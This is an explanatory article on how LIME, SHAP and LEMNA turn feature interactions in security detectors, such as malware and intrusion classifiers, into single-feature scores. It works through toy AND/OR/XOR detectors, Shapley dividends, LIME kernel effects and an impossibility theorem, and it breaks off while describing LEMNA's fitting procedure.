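# Why LIME, SHAP and LEMNA miss feature interactions, and what that costs in security

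## Attack detectors, feature scores and feature interactions

Security teams use machine learning to separate malicious files, apps and network connections from harmless ones. A learned detector is a function fitted to labelled examples. It takes a fixed list of measurements of an item, called features, and returns a score, often a probability that the item is malicious. A score above a threshold raises an alert.

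In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) built a fairly typical detector for malicious PDF files. It uses 135 features of a file's metadata and structure, such as the number of JavaScript markers, each converted to 1 if nonzero and 0 otherwise. They trained a neural network on 70% of a collection of 4,999 malicious and 5,000 benign files, and it classified 98.6% of the remaining files correctly. But the reasons any particular file scored high are spread across the network's weights, in a form that nobody can read directly.

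### Why analysts want reasons

Staff in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's alerts, face hundreds or thousands of them. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, argue that analysts can confirm an alert faster if they are told why it is probably correct. Without reasons, people tend to trust the machine too much or too little, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

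Practitioners mostly agree that explanations would help. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 of them for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Ten wanted explanations so they could check whether a model was working correctly, and nine wanted them so they could understand the security event itself. Fifteen expected a list of highlighted features to be useful, but only three had ever seen one in a security tool, so this is mostly evidence of what they hope for. Some also worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm.

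In *xNIDS*, a paper on network intrusion detectors, Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) observe that operators are unwilling to respond to a detection result alone, because the consequences of an error are too serious. Their system turns explanations into defence rules, so it matters whether the detector reacted to one feature or to a combination. If only connections with both property A and property B are malicious, a rule that blocks everything with property A will also block legitimate traffic.

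Explanations also help the people who build detectors. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) found that 58% of the studies they reviewed supported model users, such as analysts, and about 22% supported model designers, who look for features that the model should not rely on. A malware detector, for example, may have learned quirks of its training collection instead of malicious behaviour, a concern that Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) raise in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* When Guo and colleagues could explain a misclassification, they added training samples aimed at that error and retrained the model.

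### Scores for single features

The usual explanation is an attribution, which scores each feature by how much it contributed to one output of the model. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a port scan, in which an attacker tries one network port after another to find a way in. A good attribution for a port-scan alert gives high scores to the large number of connections, their short duration and the low rate of successful logins. The analyst recognises the pattern and trusts the alert. But many short connections could also come from a busy server, and a failed login from a forgotten password. The scores do not show whether the detector needed all three signs or would have fired on any one of them.

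To score a feature, an attribution method has to compare the model's output with and without it. But a detector with 135 inputs needs a value for every one, so the method replaces the missing feature with a reference value, called its baseline. For a permission that an app may or may not request, 0 is the natural baseline. For a packet length, zero, the average and the value in a harmless connection are all defensible, and they can lead to different scores. A mask is a copy of the input in which some features are set to their baselines. The simplest attribution method, occlusion, masks one feature at a time and records how much the output changes.

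Occlusion is model-agnostic, meaning that it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Guo and colleagues prefer such methods for security work because people often run pre-trained detectors whose architecture, parameters or training data they cannot inspect.

Many model-agnostic methods go further than occlusion and fit a surrogate. They query the detector on many masks of one input, fit a simple model to the answers, and present the simple model as the explanation. With 135 features there are $2^{135}$ possible masks, about $4 \times 10^{40}$, so Guo and colleagues sampled 500 per file. The simple model is very often additive:

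$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \phi_2 z_2 + \dots + \phi_d z_d$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the mask keeps feature $i$ and 0 if it sets the feature to its baseline, $\phi_0$ is a constant, and $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. An explanation is additive if it consists of a constant plus a separate term for each feature. LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, both produce additive explanations.

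The fidelity of an explanation is how well it matches what the model does when its inputs change. An additive explanation can have low fidelity because 500 masks were too few or happened to be unrepresentative. It can also have low fidelity because no sum of separate terms can reproduce what the detector does, in which case more masks will not help.

### What an interaction is

Suppose phone apps are described by two binary features. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the app reads the user's text messages. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the app sends data over the network. An app that does both could be stealing login codes. Someone might train three toy detectors on these features. AND fires only if both features are present, OR fires if at least one is, and the third returns the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

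| Reads texts ($x_1$) | Sends data ($x_2$) | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second difference | | 1 | −1 | 0 |

All three give the same output for an app that does both things, and the same output for an app that does neither. They differ in how they get from 0 to 1. The bottom row measures this with the second difference,

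$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

which is the same as $[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$: the effect of adding $x_1$ when $x_2$ is present, minus its effect when $x_2$ is absent. If the two effects are equal, the features contribute separately and the result is zero. Any other result is a pairwise interaction. In the AND detector each feature makes the other matter, so the sign is positive. In the OR detector each makes the other redundant, and the sign is negative.

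Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) give a geometric interpretation of the second difference in *How does this interaction affect me?*. If the four outputs are plotted as heights above the corners of a rectangle, the second difference is zero exactly when a flat plane passes through all four points. When each feature can take only two values, every additive function is such a plane. Under their general definition, which also covers larger groups, a set of features interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one feature in the set.

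Whether a detector shows an interaction can depend on the baseline and on which output is explained. Tsang and colleagues use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, as an example of an interaction. If both features equal 1 and the baseline is −1, the second difference is 2. With a baseline of 0, the second difference is 0 because the function only adds the features over that range. The averaging detector's scores contain no interaction, but if it raises an alert only when the score is above 0.75, its alerts match the AND column exactly.

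Occlusion removes one feature at a time from an app that has both. Under AND, removing either feature drops the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although having both features raises the output by only 1. Under OR, removing either feature changes nothing, so both score 0, and an analyst who tests features one by one will conclude that neither had anything to do with the alert. The scores add up to the total change only under the average, where each is 0.5. With two features, the sum of the scores minus the total change equals the second difference, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for AND, 0 − 1 = −1 for OR and 1 − 1 = 0 for the average. With 135 features, the gap still exists, but it combines all the interactions and does not show which features are involved. The second difference for any one pair can also depend on the values of the other 133.

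### Interaction is not feature dependence

Features can also occur together in the data. For example, most apps that read text messages may also send data out. This is called feature dependence, and it is a property of the population of apps, whereas an interaction is a property of the detector.

Feature dependence and feature interaction can each occur without the other. If a separate coin flip decided each permission in a collection of apps, the features would be independent, but the AND detector would still have a second difference of 1. For the opposite case, Mohseni and colleagues consider a malware detector that uses only a file's byte entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look. If the feature table also contains, say, a byte-frequency count that rises and falls with the entropy, the two features are dependent but do not interact, because changing the count never changes the output.

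König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, use one formula to show both interaction and dependence between features, $Y = X_1 + X_2 + cX_1X_2$. The number $c$ sets the interaction and the covariance of $X_1$ and $X_2$ sets the dependence, so one can increase either while the other stays at zero. They also show that the two effects can hide each other. With $c = \sqrt{6}$ and a covariance of 0.5, each feature alone explains half the variance of $Y$ and the pair explains all of it. The same is true when $c$ and the covariance are both zero, so looking only at how well each set of features predicts $Y$ cannot distinguish the two cases.

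Security papers often use one name for both feature dependencies and feature interactions. Guo and colleagues use "feature dependency" to describe classifiers that decide on the co-occurrence of features, which is closer to an interaction. Bhusal and colleagues criticise LIME for its "lack of feature combination" and in the next sentence credit LEMNA with capturing "feature dependency", as if these were the same thing. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) does the reverse and uses "interactions" for dependencies, referring to "interactions in the data" as well as interactions in the model.

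In one case the mix-up affects a conclusion. Mohseni and colleagues compute the "interaction information" of pairs of feature groups, meaning how much the two jointly determine the prediction beyond what each contributes alone. Independent variables can have positive interaction information. For example, two fair coin flips are independent, but they have one bit of interaction information about whether exactly one came up heads. Mohseni and colleagues are therefore wrong to take the positive values they find in EMBER-2024, a public malware dataset, as a sign that the groups are not independent. Those values reach about 0.20 bits. The correlations that the paper reports for two other datasets are much better evidence of dependence.

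Feature dependence and feature interaction need different fixes. Dependence mainly causes problems when a method masks features. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) points out that if two features are strongly correlated and a method scrambles one, the model can still get the same information from the other. In a 5G network dataset, 15 of 91 features had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some other feature. A method can respond by masking such features together or by filling in more realistic values. Neither step gives an additive explanation a term for a pair of features, so it still couldn't represent the AND detector's interaction.

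### Targeted attacks and multi-feature attacks

"Targeted attack" has two meanings. In research on fooling models, it is an attack meant to produce a particular wrong output, such as making a classifier assign malware to a chosen family. In everyday security work, it is an attack on a particular victim, such as one bank or one employee. The first meaning adds little for a detector whose only outputs are "malicious" and "harmless", because an attacker trying to evade it can only aim for "harmless".

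Neither meaning implies anything about interactions. Malware written for a single company may be detectable from one odd feature, while a mass-mailed virus may be detectable only from a combination of features. An attack is multi-feature if its effect on the model depends on several features being changed or present together, regardless of the victim or the output the attacker wants.

Such attacks are hard to explain with one score per feature, and researchers have responded in three ways. Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA to fit a more flexible surrogate than a single linear model. Tsang and colleagues query the model for second differences and score whole groups of interacting features. Others keep one score per feature and try to compute it better. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, for example, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues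 (2026) repair masks that break network rules, such as a mask that produces a non-TCP connection with TCP-only flags.

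## How LIME and SHAP reduce interactions to single-feature scores

LIME and SHAP both explain a single model output by fitting an additive surrogate to the model's outputs on masked inputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that only queries the model, as fitting a linear function on random masks by minimizing squared error. LIME does the same. The two methods differ in which masks they draw and how they weight them, and those choices determine how much of an interaction ends up in each feature's score.

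### LIME step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a four-step method for explaining how any classifier behaves near a single input.

1. Draw random masks of the input. For text, LIME deletes words, and for images it greys out patches. In security, as Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) describe in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, the masks usually set random entries of the feature list to 0.
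2. Query the model on every mask and record the output, such as the probability that the file is malicious.
3. Give each mask a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$, the width of the kernel, sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear function to the weighted answers and report its coefficients as the scores.

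Written as one objective, LIME looks for the function $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's output on mask $z$. The term $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to forbid more than $K$ nonzero scores, so that a person can read the result. They pick the $K$ features with the Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of those that remain. If a detector needs twelve features together and $K$ is ten, the explanation cannot even list them all.

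Single-feature scores can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. Each word was a problem by itself, so finding the flaw didn't require knowing how the words combined.

The same paper warns that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. It suggests measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled masks and showing that number to the user.

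### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes a principled choice of weights from cooperative game theory, the study of how players should share what they earn together. In SHAP, the players are features and the earnings are the model's output.

Start with every feature at its baseline and switch the features on one at a time, in some order. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders:

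$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here, $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

The calculation also requires a definition of an "absent" feature. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$, and approximate it by treating the features as independent or by filling in average values. For the toy phone apps the baseline is 0, so $v(S)$ is the detector's output for an app with only the permissions in $S$.

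Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive explanations with three properties. Local accuracy requires the scores plus the constant to equal the model's output on the input being explained. Missingness requires features that are already missing to get a score of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever else is present. With its usual weights, LIME violates local accuracy, consistency or both. But the theorem compares only additive explanations, and none of the three properties requires an explanation to match the model on partly masked inputs, where interactions show up.

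Computing Shapley values from the formula takes $2^d$ model outputs. KernelSHAP estimates them with LIME's regression, no penalty term and these weights:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

Here $|z|$ is the number of features that the mask keeps. With ten features, a mask that keeps one has a weight of 0.1 and a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014, so KernelSHAP gives far more weight to masks that are almost empty or almost full. LIME's kernel favours only the almost full ones. The KernelSHAP weight is infinite for the completely empty and full masks, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both.

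For example, the AND detector fires only if an app both reads texts and sends data. For an app with both permissions, the infinite weights fix $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$. On the two remaining masks, each with one permission, the detector outputs 0. The regression therefore minimises $\phi_1^2 + \phi_2^2$ while keeping the sum of the two scores at 1, which gives 1/2 each. For the OR detector, it minimises $(1-\phi_1)^2 + (1-\phi_2)^2$ under the same constraint, which again gives 1/2 each.

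### Shapley values split interactions equally

SHAP counts every interaction in full and then divides it among the features involved.

Game theorists call the joint effect of a set of features its Harsanyi dividend. It is what the set adds beyond everything that its smaller subsets already account for. *INTER* (2025), a paper on vision-language models, gives the usual formula:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

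The dividend of a single feature is the change in output from adding it to the empty mask. The dividend of a pair is the second difference, which is the change from adding both features minus their two single effects. The dividend of three features is the total change from adding them minus the three single effects and the three pairwise dividends. The dividends of all the sets add up to the difference in output between the full and empty masks.

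*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) restates a result that goes back to Harsanyi in 1963: sharing each dividend equally among the members of its set gives exactly the Shapley values. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) has the explicit version, which amounts to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

Under AND, neither permission has any effect alone and the pair has a dividend of 1, so each permission's score is 1/2. Under OR, each permission has a dividend of 1 alone, but the two are redundant together, so the pair has a dividend of −1. Adding half of that to each permission's own 1 gives a score of 1/2. Under the averaging detector, each permission has a dividend of 1/2 alone and the pair has a dividend of 0, so each score is again 1/2.

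So $2^d - 1$ dividends become $d$ scores, which for ten features means going from 1,023 numbers to 10. Infinitely many sets of dividends give the same scores, so the dividends can't be recovered even from exact scores.

The port-scan alert from earlier had three signs: many connections, short durations and few successful logins. Suppose a detector treats the signs alike, and outputs 0 when none is present and 1 when all are. It could require all three signs, any two, or just one. By symmetry the Shapley values are equal, and by local accuracy they sum to 1, so each is 1/3 in every case. The scores therefore can't be used to work out how many signs an attacker would have to hide to avoid the alert: one if the detector requires all three, two if it requires any two, and all three if it requires just one.

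### In LIME the share depends on the masks

LIME also puts part of each interaction into the scores, but how much depends on how it samples and weights its masks. With two features there is a simple formula for this. Suppose that, after weighting, a fraction $q$ of the masks keep feature 2, regardless of whether they keep feature 1. With no penalty and unlimited masks, feature 1's coefficient is the average output with it minus the average output without it:

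$$\phi_1 = \big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] + q\,\big[f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of feature 1 alone, and the second is the interaction, measured as a second difference. LIME therefore gives feature 1 a share $q$ of the interaction. With equal weights on all four masks, $q$ is 1/2, the same share as in SHAP. Both methods then give AND, OR and the average the same scores, 1/2 for each feature.

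A narrower kernel raises $q$. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived exact coefficients for the version of LIME for tables of numbers. In that version, each removed feature multiplies a mask's weight by $r = e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width. If each feature has a 1/2 chance of being kept, then $q = 1/(1+r)$, and their formula gives scores of $1/(1+r)$ for AND and $r/(1+r)$ for OR. As the kernel gets narrower, $r$ goes to 0, and the scores approach 1 for AND and 0 for OR. These are the occlusion scores, because only the original input and the masks with one feature removed still affect the fit.

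The table below adds a fourth detector, exclusive-or (XOR), which fires if exactly one of the two permissions is present. All the scores are for an app that has both permissions, and each permission gets the score shown.

| | AND | OR | Average | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend of each permission alone | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Dividend of the pair | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
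| LIME score, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| LIME intercept, equal weights | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| LIME $R^2$, equal weights | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| LIME score, very narrow kernel | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. With equal weights, the surrogates for the first three detectors differ only in their intercepts and $R^2$. The average has a different $R^2$ from AND and OR, but AND and OR have the same $R^2$ because the surrogate is off by 1/4 on every mask in both cases, with the signs of the errors reversed. Their intercepts differ, but LIME's standard display shows analysts the largest coefficients, and an intercept alone would not reveal which features interact.

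XOR is the worst case. Removing either permission would set off an alarm, but both methods give each permission a score of 0, the same as a feature the detector doesn't use. A very narrow kernel reveals the effect but gives zeros for OR, so no single width works for both.

The default kernel is wide, with $\nu = \sqrt{0.75d}$ according to Garreau and von Luxburg. With only two features and coin-flip masks, the scores would be about 0.58 for AND and 0.42 for OR. For a detector that uses only two of its 135 features, the scores would be 0.501 and 0.499.

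Garreau and von Luxburg also write that all the scores go to zero as the kernel narrows. This conflicts with their own formula, which has no penalty term and gives the limits in the table. It does fit the default software, which adds a small ridge penalty on large coefficients. Once almost all the weight is on the unmasked input, the data provide very little information about any feature, so the penalty pulls the scores to zero.

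For continuous features, default LIME divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data. It picks a bin at random and counts the feature as present if that bin contains the original value. This keeps a feature a quarter of the time, rather than half the time as a coin flip would. If all samples are weighted equally, each feature scores 1/4 when the detector needs both in their original bins, and 3/4 when it needs at least one. These two detectors now get different scores, but each feature would also score 1/4 in a detector that adds 1/4 for each feature present, with no interaction. An analyst could infer an interaction from the score only by already knowing how strong each feature is alone.

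Some of LIME's errors have nothing to do with interactions. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a purely linear model of ten features, for an input near the middle of its range. Going from four bins to five made practically every score vanish, because the input now fell in the central bin and the bins on either side cancelled out. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), had already shown that a poor choice of parameters can make important features of a linear model disappear. Low fidelity in a security study of LIME is therefore not necessarily due to interactions, even if the study used plenty of masks.

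### When many features must all be present

AND with two features is a mild case, since an additive surrogate still captures two thirds of the variation. Suppose instead that a detector outputs 1 only if $k$ particular features are all present, that each mask keeps each feature with probability one half, and that all masks have equal weight.

Each of the $k$ features has a Shapley value of $1/k$, because in any order the output changes only when the last of them is added, and each is equally likely to be last.

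LIME's coefficient for one of the $k$ features is the average output over masks that keep that feature minus the average over masks that remove it. Among the masks that keep it, a fraction $2^{-(k-1)}$ also keep the other $k-1$ features. The output is 1 for those masks and 0 for all others, so the coefficient is $2^{-(k-1)}$.

To get $R^2$, divide the variance that the surrogate reproduces by the variance of the output. A coin flip has a variance of 1/4, so the $k$ terms together reproduce $k \cdot 4^{-(k-1)} \cdot \tfrac14 = k\,4^{-k}$. The output is 1 with probability $2^{-k}$ and has a variance of $2^{-k}(1-2^{-k})$. The ratio is

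$$R^2 = \frac{k}{2^k - 1}$$

| Features required ($k$) | Shapley value | LIME coefficient | LIME $R^2$ | Chance that 500 masks all miss the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | about 1 in 8 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 61% |

The last column is $(1 - 2^{-k})^{500}$. LEMNA's PDF experiment used 500 masks per file, so that is a realistic number.

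For $k = 5$, 500 masks are enough, since about 16 of them contain the whole combination. Random error in the score of a feature that the detector ignores is about 0.016, well below the true scores of 0.0625, so LIME would very probably rank the right five features at the top. But the surrogate describes the detector poorly. It predicts $(k+1)/2^k$, or about 0.19, on the unmasked file, where the detector outputs 1. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) note in *Can I Trust You More?* that linear LIME often has an error on the input it explains, and they add terms for groups of features to get a closer fit.

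SHAP's surrogate matches the detector on the unmasked file by construction, so its errors occur on masked versions of the file. With one of the five features removed, the surrogate predicts 0.8 and the detector outputs 0. Hiding any one feature is therefore enough to avoid detection, but someone who reads the five scores of 0.2 as five separate pieces of evidence would expect it to help an attacker only a little.

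For $k = 10$, sampling is also a problem. In 61% of runs with 500 masks, every masked file gets an output of 0, so the regression gives every feature a score of zero. Adding the unmasked file to the sample hardly helps, since it contains all the features, including the ones the detector ignores. With 5,000 masks, the chance of missing the combination falls below 1%, but the random error is still about 0.0009 per score, compared with true scores of 0.002. Even with unlimited masks, $R^2$ would still be 0.01.

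How soon the sampling problem starts depends on the sampler. Default quartile bins keep each feature a quarter of the time, so five features are all kept in only 1 mask out of 1,024, the same rate as ten features under coin flips. The problem is much milder for text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that LIME first picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words. Many masks therefore keep most of the text, and in a long document $k$ given words are all kept about $1/(k+1)$ of the time, or 1 in 11 for ten words. With a wide kernel, their formulas imply a score of about $6/((k+1)(k+2))$ for each required word, which is 0.14 for five words and 0.045 for ten.

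Mardaoui and Garreau prove that if a model checks whether certain words are all present, LIME gives those words large scores and the rest small ones, which they call a satisfying property. This guarantees that LIME finds the words, but not that it shows how they combine.

*GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's scores are stable once the number of uniformly random masks reaches a bound that grows with $2^{4d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. For 135 features, that is far more masks than anyone could run. But the bound is only a sufficient condition, and the five-feature example shows that far fewer masks can be enough for a particular detector.

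### An impossibility theorem about local questions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a similar but seemingly much stronger result. They asked whether a user can tell from a feature's score how the model behaves when that feature changes a little, including whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the output and whether the output responds to the feature at all.

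Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

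The user applies a test to the scores to choose between two hypotheses about the model, for example "rising" and "falling". The test's sensitivity and specificity are its success rates under each hypothesis, in each case for the model on which it does worst. Under the theorem's assumptions, the two rates sum to at most 1, the same sum a coin flip achieves.

In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build a model that has any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. A model with one feature illustrates why this is possible. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Two detectors that both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input therefore both get a score of 1, even if one is still rising when it reaches the input and the other has passed its peak and is falling.

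This example has only one feature, so it has no interactions. Bilodeau and colleagues also illustrate their result with one-feature models. The problem comes from summarising a curve by its two ends, so the theorem is a separate reason to distrust SHAP on local questions, not evidence that interactions make SHAP fail.

The theorem rests on three assumptions, which exclude some features used in security. First, the feature must vary continuously in a neighbourhood of its current value, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few values. Second, the baseline must give some weight to values outside that neighbourhood. Third, the model class must include functions that have the chosen local behaviour and are piecewise linear elsewhere, a condition that reasonably sized neural networks meet. Packet lengths and durations can meet the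 first condition, but an Android app's permissions and the 135 binary PDF features cannot. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's scores need not be complete.

Even where the theorem applies, it covers the worst case over a whole class of models, so it does not show that SHAP misleads about any particular trained detector. Bilodeau and colleagues do have one average-case result, in which the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time for a simple family of one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient.

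They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, none from security, with ten neural networks for each. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better. But they ran LIME with small random perturbations and no bins, so this is weak evidence of how it performs with its default settings. On images, every method was near chance.

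*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) claims that additive attributions fail even on extremely simple functions with a single group of "correlated" features. It presents this as a bleaker result than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, who it says assume complex functions with many linear pieces. This overstates the difference, because Bilodeau and colleagues need a rich class of models to choose from, but the models they construct are very simple. *Sum-of-Parts* does add a positive result for scores given to groups of features, which the other paper lacks.

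Bilodeau and colleagues suggest instead deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying it to find out. In their example, roughly 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and in general the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

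### Shapley residuals as a warning

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) measures the interactions that Shapley values leave out. One of its examples compares two models, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. When all three features equal 1 and the baseline is 0, both models output 3 and every feature gets a Shapley value of 1, even though $x_2$ and $x_3$ have no effect without each other in the second model.

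Kumar and colleagues treat the masks as the corners of a cube with one dimension per feature. Each edge connects two masks that differ in one feature, and its value is the change in output from adding that feature. A feature's edges all have the same value unless it interacts with another feature. For each feature, the method keeps the values on that feature's edges, sets all other edges to zero, and finds the function on the corners whose differences along the edges are as close as possible to these values. The feature's Shapley value is the function's value at the corner where all features are present minus its value at the corner where none are. The mismatch that remains on the edges is the Shapley residual.

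For two features, the calculation can be done by hand. Under AND, adding the first permission changes the output by 0 if the second is absent and by 1 if it is present. The best-fitting function rises by 1/2 in total and is off by 1/4 on each of the four edges, so the residual has length 1/2. Under OR, the errors have the same size but opposite signs, so the length is also 1/2. The length is 0 for the average and 1 for XOR. In all four cases, it is half the absolute value of the second difference.

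Kumar and colleagues prove that a set of features has a residual of zero if the model is the sum of a function of that set and a function of the remaining features. In the product model, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each have a nonzero residual, but the pair has a residual of zero, which means that the two interact only with each other. Residuals for sets can therefore locate an interaction, but this requires checking many sets.

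This holds if the method fills in absent features independently of the present ones, as KernelSHAP does. If the filled-in values depend on the present ones, correlated features can produce a residual even when the model has no interactions. Kumar and colleagues give the example of $x_1 + 3x_2$, where both residuals are proportional to the correlation between the features.

Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree on real data to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. For one reading, the tree's average prediction was 0.24. Fixing only the light level raised it to 0.40, fixing only the hour gave 0.25, and fixing both gave 0.01. Light therefore added 0.16 if it was fixed first and subtracted 0.24 if it was fixed second. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −0.04, which makes light seem to hardly matter. The large residual shows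 that two strong and opposite effects have nearly cancelled.

A residual serves as a warning, and Kumar and colleagues are clear that it is not an explanation. Their experiments report only the residual's length relative to the changes in output that the feature causes, and AND and OR both get 0.5 on that scale. They did not test whether the warnings help people make better decisions. The exact calculation also needs the output for every mask, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features, far fewer than the PDF detector's 135.

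## Whether LEMNA's nonlinear approximation solves the problem

LIME's linear surrogate has no term for interactions between features. LEMNA (Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation) uses a more flexible surrogate, but it draws its masks the same way LIME does and still gets its information about the detector only from queries.

Guo and colleagues argue that a single linear function fails on security models for two reasons. The first is that a detector's decision boundary can bend sharply close to the input. The boundary is then roughly straight only in a tiny region around the input. Most masked versions of the input fall outside that region, so the fitted line roughly averages several different slopes.

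The other reason is that many security models take sequences as input, and neighbouring features in a sequence depend on each other. One of Guo and colleagues' test cases is a detector of function starts. A compiled program is a long string of bytes, and anyone taking it apart needs to know where each function begins. The detector is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step of a sequence to the next. It takes up to 200 bytes and estimates the probability that a function starts at each one. The byte 55 is much better evidence of a start when 89 e5 comes next, because these three bytes are the standard opening of a function. Guo and colleagues say that a linear regression treats such bytes as independent and therefore gets the boundary wrong.

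### The mixture and the fused lasso

LEMNA addresses the bending boundary with a mixture of $K$ linear regressions:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,(\beta_k x + \epsilon_k)$$

Here $x$ is a masked input and $y$ is the detector's output on it. Each component $k$ has its own list of coefficients $\beta_k$, one per feature, and its own normally distributed noise $\epsilon_k$ with variance $\sigma_k^2$. The weights $\pi_k$ add up to 1. To fit the model, Guo and colleagues rewrite it as a probability distribution, in which one of the $K$ regressions produces each output:

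$$y_i \sim \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, N(\beta_k x_i,\ \sigma_k^2)$$

For neighbouring features that belong together, LEMNA adds a constraint called the fused lasso, which limits how much the coefficients can change from one feature to the next. With $M$ features, every component has to satisfy

$$\sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S$$

A small $S$ forces neighbouring features to have almost equal coefficients. The usual fused lasso, as in Breheny's lecture notes on high-dimensional data, also penalises the size of the coefficients, which pushes unimportant ones to zero. LEMNA leaves that penalty out.

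The fitting procedure is expectation-maximization, which alternates between assigning the masks to components and refitting the components.

1. Guess starting values for all weights, coefficients and variances.
2. For each mask, calculate how likely it is that each component produced the detector's output. The probability for component $k$ is $\pi_k N(y_i \mid \beta_k x_i, \sigma_k^2)$ divided by the sum of the same expression over all components. Assign the masks to components accordingly.
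3. Set each $\pi_k$ to the component's share of the masks and each $\sigma_k^2$ to its average squared error. Refit each $\beta_k$ to the component's own masks, subject to the fused-lasso constraint.
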